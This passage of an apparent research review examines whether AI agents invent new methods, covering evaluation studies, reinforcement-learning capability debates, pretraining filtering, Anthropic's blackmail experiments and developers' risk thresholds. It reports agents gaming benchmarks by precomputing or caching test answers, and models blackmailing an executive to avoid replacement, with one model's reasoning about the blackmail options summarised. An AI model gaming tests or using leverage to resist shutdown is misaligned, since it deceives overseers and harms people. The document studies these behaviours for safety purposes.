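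GPT-5 was also rating its own work. Bhushan and colleagues checked for favouritism using a second model and found none. They also had people label 300 attempts, and those labels correlated at 0.73 with GPT-5's ratings. But both checks concerned whether an attempt differed from the agent's own earlier attempts. It is harder to judge whether an attempt differed from thousands of human solutions, and they report no similar human check for that.

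Li and colleagues checked much more carefully for false claims of novelty than for missed novelty. They told the judge to choose an ordinary category whenever it was uncertain, because they considered overlooking something new a smaller mistake than calling standard work novel. They then reviewed by hand only the solutions the judge had called novel, so they couldn't find any it had missed. If the judge missed novelty in 2% of the other 249 solutions, the total would rise from three to eight. That would still be only about 3% of solutions, so the conclusion that novelty was rare is fairly safe, but the 1.2% figure is not precise.

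The judge's instructions also listed signs of novelty, and one example was very close to what LongCat did in one of the three cases. The example was to turn a bit-flip attack into an analysis of which weight would make the network collapse. Most of the researchers work at Meituan, the Chinese company that develops LongCat, so an outside reviewer would have been useful.

The judge in the computer architecture study was Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that was also one of the four models being compared. To count as novel, a design had to do more than combine and tune up to three known designs. Random eviction is a textbook method, so a stricter judge might have found no new mechanism, while a more generous one might have found several. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels need calibration, and that computer architecture often advances by using known ideas in the right place.

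The low rates don't show that agents are less inventive than people would be on the same tasks, because only the Kaggle study graded human work in the same way. Li and colleagues had an expert's solution to every task but didn't report which of the eight categories those solutions fell into. An engineer asked to speed up BM25 would almost certainly build an inverted index too. Breakthroughs were also rare among the human patents that Kaplan and Vakili studied.

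### Why the mathematical results look so different

Agents invented almost nothing in these studies, yet OpenAI's October 2026 release included a proof centred on an undocumented code. One reason for the difference is that the studies tested public models available by early summer, while OpenAI used a later model that it hadn't released.

Differences in computing budget explain less than one might expect. GPT-5.5 used an average of 70 minutes and 3.2 million tokens per engineering task, and GLM-5.2 used 29.4 million tokens. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate a similar range of tokens for each October result. The engineering totals count what the agent read as well as what it wrote, so they overstate how much it thought. Still, the agents in Li and colleagues' study often had time left, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to stop early. Lyu and colleagues set a much tighter budget, allowing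 an agent 20 actions and three tests. But when they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro more attempts on a hard task, its score soon levelled off below the best human method.

The rewards probably matter more. An agent that can get a perfect score with an inverted index has no reason to look for anything better. But a mathematical problem usually stays open because specialists have tried the known methods and failed, so an agent working on one has much more to gain from a new idea, and a solution is more likely to contain one.

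We also hear about mathematical successes far more than failures. OpenAI's overall success rate was 6%, but some of the full solutions in the October release only combined known methods, so fewer than 6% of its attempts, and perhaps far fewer, led to a full solution with a new component. The engineering studies count every task, including the many that needed nothing new. If we count mathematical attempts the same way, the rates of invention in the two fields may not be very far apart. This comparison is rough, because partial solutions and failed attempts may also have contained new ideas. Even a low rate of invention can produce important results if developers can afford thousands of attempts and can recognise the few that succeed.

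### Loopholes and new methods

Li and colleagues also found that 16 solutions (6.3%) exploited the evaluation, compared with three that were novel. The exploits are the more important finding for safety.

One task was to calculate, as quickly as possible, how many single-letter edits separate the two texts in each of a million pairs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 studied the test program and worked out how it generated its supposedly random pairs. Its solution recreated all one million pairs and calculated the answers during the warm-up, before the clock started, so it only had to look them up during the timed test. The solution got a perfect score but would have been useless for comparing any other text.

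When the best solution to a task departed from standard practice, the agent had more often found a fault in the test than a new method. The score doesn't show which of these happened. An agent doesn't need to invent anything to exploit a test, since copying a random-number generator and storing answers in advance are well-known techniques.

The ratio of 16 loopholes to three novel solutions is uncertain. GPT-5.5 accounts for eight of the loopholes, which appeared in 22% of its 36 solutions, compared with about 4% for the other six models together. Those six produced all three novel solutions, so without GPT-5.5 the count is eight to three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. And if the judge missed something new in about 6% of the 233 solutions it put in neither group, novel solutions would be as common as loopholes.

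The way the researchers chose and labelled solutions also favoured loopholes. They kept only the best of three attempts, so a loophole with a perfect score would usually be kept, while an original method that scored slightly less than a conventional one would not. They also never counted a loophole as novel, however clever it was. This makes sense for judging research quality, but it means that the study compares legitimate new methods with all loopholes, including any that nobody had used before.

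The other studies offer some support for the finding but don't provide comparable counts. Lyu and colleagues normally limit the size of the models that agents submit. When they removed the limit, some agents raised their scores by making the model bigger instead of improving the method, and a few of these submissions beat the best human result. Another task asked only for a better way to use a trained model, but GPT-5.4 also changed the training.

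Wang and colleagues blocked the most direct shortcuts, such as reading hidden answers, and saw milder problems. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the starting file unchanged in two of the six coding tasks without a simulator. Gemma 4 31B described one mechanism in its design document and implemented a different one. These problems may be signs of poor work more than attempts to exploit anything. The number of loopholes a study finds also depends on how many its designers left open, so 6.3% is not a general rate of cheating by agents.

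Agents can carry a loophole from one task to another. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues had each model write down lessons from a finished task and gave it those lessons at the start of a new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a technique it called "semantic mocking". In a later task, it had to speed up SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It calculated the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62 on the scale from 0 to 1, but the function was no faster.

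Li and colleagues warn that optimising harder for the same scores may strengthen this behaviour without improving the research. They didn't train a model to test this, but the concern is reasonable. If a loophole scores as high as a real improvement, and agents find loopholes more often, reinforcement learning will more often strengthen the use of loopholes.

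## Where an agent's means come from

An agent's methods can come from its pretraining text, from what it learned by trial and error in reinforcement learning, and from whatever it reads while it works, including messages from other agents. We can't tell where any of its methods came from by measuring how often agents produce new ones. Researchers measure how much reinforcement learning adds by comparing a model before and after that training. They test how much the pretraining text matters by changing the text, training a new model and checking whether it behaves differently.

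### Counting what a model can reach

Most comparisons of the first kind use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With one attempt, this measures how reliable a model is, but with hundreds it measures roughly what the model can solve at all.

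Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. The table gives the average over the two problems.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
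| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model does nearly three times as well as the base model with one attempt, but the base model does better with eight. With eight attempts, the base model usually solves A and occasionally solves B.

The model can lose its ability to solve B because training relies on small samples. Developers often have the model try each problem eight times per round. At a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, so a round rarely produces a correct answer to B that can be rewarded. Meanwhile, training keeps strengthening whatever works on A, which may not work on B.

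In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts.

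With that many attempts, a model can reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The curves also crossed in programming, where luck is an even less likely explanation because an answer has to pass a whole set of tests.

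Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. It was already fairly likely to write them, although this check covered only two competition problems. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its score at every number of attempts.

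Researchers were still finding the same pattern in late 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that this kind of training mainly redistributes probability among attempts the model already makes, so any expansion of the model's abilities has to come from outside, such as from a search program or another model's solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changed models' final outputs without reshaping how they represent arithmetic errors internally.

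Even if the sceptics are right about all this, it doesn't follow that the trained model's methods come from human writing. A language model gives every possible text some probability, including proofs that nobody has written. If a base model wrote such a proof once in ten thousand attempts and training raised that to once in ten, training would have added nothing in Yue and colleagues' sense, but the proof would still be new. Their experiments compare a model with its earlier version, so they are weak evidence for approximate retrieval.

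The difference between succeeding once in ten thousand attempts and once in ten also matters in practice, because an agent working on a live system can't fail thousands of times before it succeeds.

### Gains that the average hides

*ProRL* (2025) was an early reply to Yue and colleagues. It argued that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026).

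In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that the curves cross but dispute what the crossing means. If one of eight training attempts succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably near one in eight. At exactly one in eight, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 1.4 in a quadrillion, so more training on the problem can't noticeably raise pass@256. But it can still narrow the range of answers the model gives, and that narrowing affects other problems.

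Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. When they trained a model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised its single-attempt score on two test sets from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered its pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. This looks like the opposite of the *ProRL* result, but their model was repeating the same problems, so what a model practises on may matter more than the number of training steps.

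They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but the average still fell because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model could solve. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. This is surprising because the software has no correct answer to reward in those cases and can only make the wrong ones less likely.

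The gains were modest, though. Chen and colleagues' final method, which concentrates training on unsolved problems, left pass@256 within half a point of the base model's on three of four test sets. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. Showing that a model can't solve a problem is also hard. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. So a falling average doesn't prove that training added nothing, but these results are weak evidence that it added much.

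The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that it mostly improved reliability when the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint. The proposed explanation is that a model already trained on the solutions refines them, while other models must search for their own. This can't fully explain the crossings Yue and colleagues found in mathematics unless the models' pretraining text already contained many worked solutions, because most of those models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

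### Learning to combine skills

Ordinary mathematics problems are a poor test of whether a skill is new, because outsiders rarely know everything a model read in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that transform strings of letters. As a simple illustration, if *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles its last letter, then *g*(*f*("cat")) is "tacc".

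In one experiment, researchers first taught a model what each function does, using ordinary next-word prediction. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that needed two functions in a row. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised, and then longer chains. The ability carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew the individual skills that task required. Next-word training on the same data produced none of these effects.

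The model learned to combine functions only when the training problems required it. Yuan and colleagues report that a model trained by reinforcement learning on single functions became excellent at those but still couldn't combine them. They also argue that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only on tasks where the base model already does well given enough attempts, which leaves little room to show a new skill.

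Their finding about single skills helps explain some apparently conflicting results. In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, models that practised two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that needed both. Most scores stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry, in which practising combined tasks improves the single skills but practising single skills may not be enough for combined tasks. For example, an agent that can search a database and update a calendar still has to learn how the result of one step determines the next.

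Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has seen no examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that their model had picked up a general habit of combining steps in pretraining, which researchers can't rule out when they start from a large existing model.

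Models also learn some types of combination more easily than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve problems with more numbers than in training, and problems whose solutions had tree shapes it had not seen. The model mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and still performed poorly on some lopsided shapes.

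All these skills are combinations of known parts, like Claude's airline route, so the experiments are evidence of recombination but don't settle whether agents can invent. If Yuan and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps should make agents better at finding such combinations, including ones that no text describes.

### An artificial language with known rules

Abdulsalam and colleagues also controlled the pretraining. They invented a language of 20 symbols with rules for replacing one symbol with a string, and trained a small model from scratch on examples that applied one rule at a time. During later reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol. The software rewarded it only for ending on the right symbol in the right format, and didn't check the steps in between.

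The researchers also limited the answer to 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" can go straight to "a". Because the researchers knew every rule, they could tell whether each shortcut was valid or a false step that happened to lead to the right answer.

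The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. That is about 33,000 failed attempts, so its average success rate on these problems was very probably below one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Single-rule steps were the most common in its solutions at first, but valid shortcuts became more common after about 12,500 rounds of training.

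Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts was simpler than reinforcement learning and improved it faster at first, but the gains then levelled off. The model tried plenty of shortcuts under both methods. Imitation copied everything in a successful attempt, including false steps. Reinforcement learning compared successes with failures on the same problem, which discouraged steps that were common in the failures.

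The pretraining text still mattered a great deal, because valid shortcuts became common only when the pretraining examples often had several shrinking steps in a row. In a comparison run with a similar share of shrinking steps but fewer in a row, the model developed the shortcuts much less well. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds the procedures from ingredients that pretraining supplies.

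They then repeated the central test on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, using the task of simplifying logic circuits. They gave the circuits' components meaningless names and taught the model to remove one component at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the length limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. It also learned to reduce "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, which nobody had demonstrated and no training problem had required. It applied this correctly in seven of nine circuits.

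This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can add methods that a base model practically never uses. Some of the gain comes from the length limit, because a base model with more room might have solved more problems step by step. The shortcuts also compress known rules, so they are recombinations of those rules, and the circuit identity is in any logic textbook. But mathematicians make progress in a similar way when they turn a long derivation into a lemma and use it as a single step.

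None of these experiments used a model close to those behind the mathematical results of 2026. If the base version of such a model, given comparable computing power, solved most of the problems that the trained version solved, that would support the sceptics. The opposing view would gain support if the base model failed even with as much computing power as the whole training run used, and if the trained model's solutions depended on steps that a search of the pretraining text didn't find. Only the developers can run these tests, because outsiders have neither the base models nor the text.

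### Tracing answers to documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues estimated how much individual pretraining documents had influenced the answers of two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not the answers to simple mathematical ones. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence the answers to others of the same type, and they often demonstrated a procedure, such as a formula or a piece of code.

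This was early evidence that models can take a method from a text and apply it to a case the text doesn't contain. Under the definitions used here, that is still retrieval, because the means is documented and the model only fits it to new numbers. However, the influence scores are estimates and covered only a sample of the pretraining text. Training a second model without certain documents tests their influence more directly, but it takes far more compute.

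### Removing knowledge from the text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first filtered out biology that could be relevant to weapons by removing documents that contained listed technical terms. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that added test. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

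The filtered models also resisted learning the relevant biology through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it. Previous safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within several hundred steps. This suggests that those safeguards had hidden the knowledge, while the filter had kept the models from acquiring it.

The models didn't work out the missing biology from the rest of what they had read, so for this kind of knowledge the means did depend on the text. But such facts come from experiments, and a person couldn't deduce most of them either. The models were also small and had no training in long reasoning. A clever plan made of familiar steps is different, because all the steps can remain in the training data even after every text that describes the plan is removed.

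The filter also didn't stop models from using information given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An agent with a search tool could therefore find a documented method that its developers had kept out of pretraining.

Other researchers had tried filtering out toxic and harmful text, with less success, and some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, and works less well for tendencies such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests, which don't need precise knowledge. Blackmail needs very little precise knowledge, so if they are right, filtering would probably work less well against it too.

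### Changing what the text says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether stories and articles about AI influence how a model behaves when it plays the role of an AI. They compared four models of the same size as O'Brien's. They trained one on ordinary web text, another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. These documents described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

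They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI designs its own successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per scenario. They used the remaining scenarios to test whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

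| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Text about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and the effect spread to scenarios that the documents didn't cover. Extra text about bad behaviour had a small effect where the documents matched the scenario and none elsewhere. A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are not clear signs of a preference for misconduct, while 6% and 9% are much clearer signs of a preference for good behaviour.

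The differences persisted after all the models received the same further training to be helpful and safe. When the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. The model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, but they haven't established this. Their further training left out the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use to build reasoning models.

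This experiment shows that text about AI affects which action a model chooses. It can't show where the model would get the idea for an action, because every question supplied both options. Models of this size also couldn't carry out a long task with tools, so the evidence on agents has to come from larger models, whose pretraining text outsiders can't change.

### The blackmail study

The most disputed case is in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one experiment, a model worked as an email agent called Alex at a fictional company. Its instructions were to serve American interests, and nobody had asked it to do anything harmful. It learned from the company's emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

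Most of the 16 models tested sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and GPT-4o 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did 12% of the time after a small addition to it.

The blackmail threat was retrieval by the definition used here, since the model adapted a very well documented tactic to the names and times in the emails. People disagree about how the model arrived at it. Some think it continued a familiar plot in which a machine facing shutdown turns on its makers. Others think it worked out from the situation that a threat was the best way to protect its goal.

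To make the results easier to compare, Anthropic tried to design the scenario so that only blackmail would work. The emails implied that employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. A reader of thrillers would recognise the affair as material for blackmail.

The model's written reasoning looks more like planning. In a demonstration with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model noted that it had seven minutes left and listed five options: doing nothing, threatening Kyle, telling his wife, telling all the staff, and asking him to talk. It weighed each one and rejected a polite conversation as unlikely to work in time. But as with planning puzzles, the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its choice. The model may also have learned this way of weighing options from thrillers,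 where characters do the same.

Two further results are just as ambiguous. Models showed no such behaviour when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals. We would expect this of a planner with nothing to protect, but also of a model continuing a story, because without a threat to the machine there is no plot to continue. In another experiment, Claude misbehaved more often when it had concluded that the situation was real than when it had concluded that it was a test. This makes it less likely that Claude was knowingly playing along with a fiction, though a model can follow the pattern of a story without recognising it as a story.

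### Anthropic's later explanation

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues gave Anthropic's fuller account of the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They had considered three explanations: training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, bad habits might have spread from training on other skills, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on expectations from pretraining.

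They mostly blame a gap in Claude's safety training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety examples were conversations, with none of the tool use that an email agent needs. They argue that in this unfamiliar setting, Claude treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, a press report, quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

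The evidence against the first explanation is fairly good. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the account, describes a scaled-down run of the alignment part of later training on a smaller model, in which the rate of misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. If that training had been teaching the model to misbehave, the rate should have risen.

Other tests are relevant to the story explanation. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model had drifted away from the character it learned in safety training. They also trained models on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AI systems, which significantly reduced misconduct even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a larger experiment that added documents about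 the constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

These results show that pretraining-style text affects how likely a model is to blackmail someone. They are much weaker evidence that the model was repeating a particular plot. A treatment can work without reversing the original cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. One of Anthropic's most efficient treatments contained no stories, only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice.

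That treatment worked as well as a much larger set of examples in which the model itself faced temptations like those in the tests and explained why it would resist. Those examples had cut average misconduct across three tests, including one for blackmail, from 22% to about 3%. Examples that showed only the right action, without good reasons, had cut it to 15%. A model that merely copied plots might have learned more from the action-only examples, since they gave nearly the same scene a better ending. This suggests that the model's reasons had some influence on what it did, which fits the planning view a little better.

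According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in this test. That score alone doesn't mean the underlying problem is gone. Sonnet 4.5's rate fell to near zero after training on similar scenarios, but the model still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four newer kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and coaching whistleblowers. Stories about evil machines are a less convincing source for the coaching, because an AI that coaches whistleblowers isn't a stock character in science fiction, although human writing does cover whistleblowing.

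### Telling a plot from a plan

Better evidence would come from scenarios in which following a plot and planning lead to different actions. Researchers could keep the familiar story but make the threat useless, for example by adding an email in which Kyle tells his wife and colleagues about the affair himself. A model that was following the plot would often threaten him anyway, while one that was planning would stop or try something else because it no longer had any leverage.

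Researchers could also keep the leverage but disguise the plot, much as Kambhampati's group renamed the actions in Blocksworld. They could invent a society in which an official might lose his post if anyone learned that he had entered a building by the wrong door, a secret no thriller depends on. If models used it against him about as often as they used the affair, they would have to be working out what gives one party power over another. If they used it far less often, the familiar plot would be the better explanation.

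A third experiment would remove stories of blackmail and of rebellious machines from pretraining but leave in the ordinary facts that people have secrets and fear exposure. If a capable agent still arrived at blackmail, it would have put the tactic together from those facts. Tice and colleagues' models each took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip to train and were still too small to work as agents, so at present only a large developer could afford the experiment.

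The answer may well differ from one model to another. GPT-4 failed at disguised planning problems in 2023, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had little trouble with them in 2026. The models that blackmailed Kyle were released between the two.

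## The view that only unprecedented means mark a break

The models in Anthropic's blackmail study used a method that people have known about for centuries, whether they worked out a plan or followed a familiar plot. On one view of AI safety, this makes the case much less worrying, because defenders already know how to deal with documented means. An agent that uses one may surprise its designers but doesn't give them a new kind of problem. Only an unprecedented means, which nobody had used or described before, would call for different safety methods.

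A method can be new to its designers, absent from the training text, new to humanity, or made of new components. On this view, only newness to humanity matters. People rarely defend the view in this pure form, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both included part of it in their rules for deciding when a model needs extra protection.

### Prepared defences

Suppose thieves often send a bank's staff fake emails in which the chief executive asks for an urgent payment. The bank has seen enough of these emails to teach staff to recognise them. It also has records of how often they work, and it requires a second person to approve any large payment. If an AI agent starts writing the emails, the second approval works as before, even if the agent's designers never imagined it would do this.

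The bank can use the records to estimate an upper limit on how often a trick works. If thieves have tried a trick 3,000 times and it has never worked, the bank can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.1%. At exactly 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 failures would be only 5%. The bank has no such limit for a trick nobody has tried, which might work once in a million attempts or every time.

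Designers can also avoid being surprised by a documented method by learning more beforehand. Anyone worried about loopholes in the airline policy could have asked a ticket agent or read United's website. But reading won't reveal a method that nobody has described. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues used on pretraining text has the same limit, because it can only remove what somebody has written.

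*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety rules, argues that people will probably misuse models on a small scale, and that others will notice, before anyone misuses them on a large scale. This applies to models that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can withdraw them. Early cases would give defenders time to prepare, but only if they recognise those cases as attacks, which is easier when the method is familiar.

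The argument is weaker for defences that don't depend on recognising the method. The bank's second approval limits what any trick can achieve, even a new one. Some defences against AI agents work similarly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring software that searches agents' actions and reasoning for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A new way of stealing data would still fall within that search, though it may be harder to detect.

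### OpenAI's two thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the first of two thresholds, "High", if it significantly increases existing risks. It reaches the second, "Critical", if it could plausibly open a "qualitatively new" route to such harm, one with "no ready precedent".

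At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. So whether OpenAI may continue developing a model can depend on whether the threat is existing or unprecedented.

OpenAI explains its concern about novelty most clearly in the part on cybersecurity, where it says novel operations are generally the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Unpredictability is the problem an untried trick poses for the bank. Scarcity is a more puzzling reason, since we usually worry less about rare attacks. The concern may be that defenders get little practice against them. Novel attacks have been scarce because they take skilled people a long time to develop, and a model that could develop them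 with little skilled labor would remove that protection.

The specific thresholds follow the general definitions only loosely.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a known or new biological one without human involvement |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human involvement, or plans and carries out new attack strategies when given only a goal |
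| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model could reach Critical in biology by making a known threat without needing human help, or in self-improvement by using ordinary research methods very quickly. The absence of people or the speed would be unprecedented, but the method could be entirely familiar.

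High also requires a kind of novelty. OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it is "net new", meaning that the outcome could not have been caused at the same scale, at the same cost or by the same type of attacker with the tools of 2021. A novice making a known weapon can therefore count as net new, even though the weapon and the method are both old.

OpenAI hasn't replaced these thresholds so far. In May 2026 it described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August it promised to revise the framework because it needed a broader approach, but in September it was still applying the same thresholds.

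### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) separates known from novel threats even more explicitly, with one chapter on known chemical and biological weapons and another on novel ones. The first covers individuals or small groups with few resources. The second covers better-resourced teams, perhaps including experts, that might cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic calls this latter threat model "inherently uncertain".

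The report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's safeguards against known weapons were software that blocked dangerous exchanges as they happened, rewards for outsiders who found ways around it, checks on users who were exempt from it, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic listed only continued monitoring of the model's capabilities for novel weapons, because it judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help anyone develop them.

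Even so, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty, which is slightly higher. We would expect this from the prepared-defences argument. Anthropic was more confident about the threat it had defences against, although its model could provide more information about that threat. The greater potential damage from a novel weapon may also explain part of the difference.

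By mid-2026, Anthropic's models were closer to the threshold for novel weapons. *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, from gentic.news, reports that Claude Mythos 5 met the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and that Anthropic introduced protections in response to both. The exact position of a threshold matters less if a developer takes precautions before a model reaches it.

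Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The threshold used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. In the August 2026 risk report, it applies to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic concluded that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift, meaning help beyond what they could get elsewhere, but that the models didn't meet the new threshold.

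Under the old wording, that conclusion seems to describe a model that has crossed the threshold, or at least might have. There is still a reasonable case for the change. "Significantly help" is vague, and a good search engine might qualify. If a shortage of experts is the main obstacle to developing new weapons, it makes sense to ask whether a model can replace the experts.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) accepts that this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers nothing else. He expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer them to keep to the original wording even if that has drawbacks, because a commitment means little if it changes when it starts to matter. But he also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing a threshold, and he thinks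 their recent release decisions have been good.

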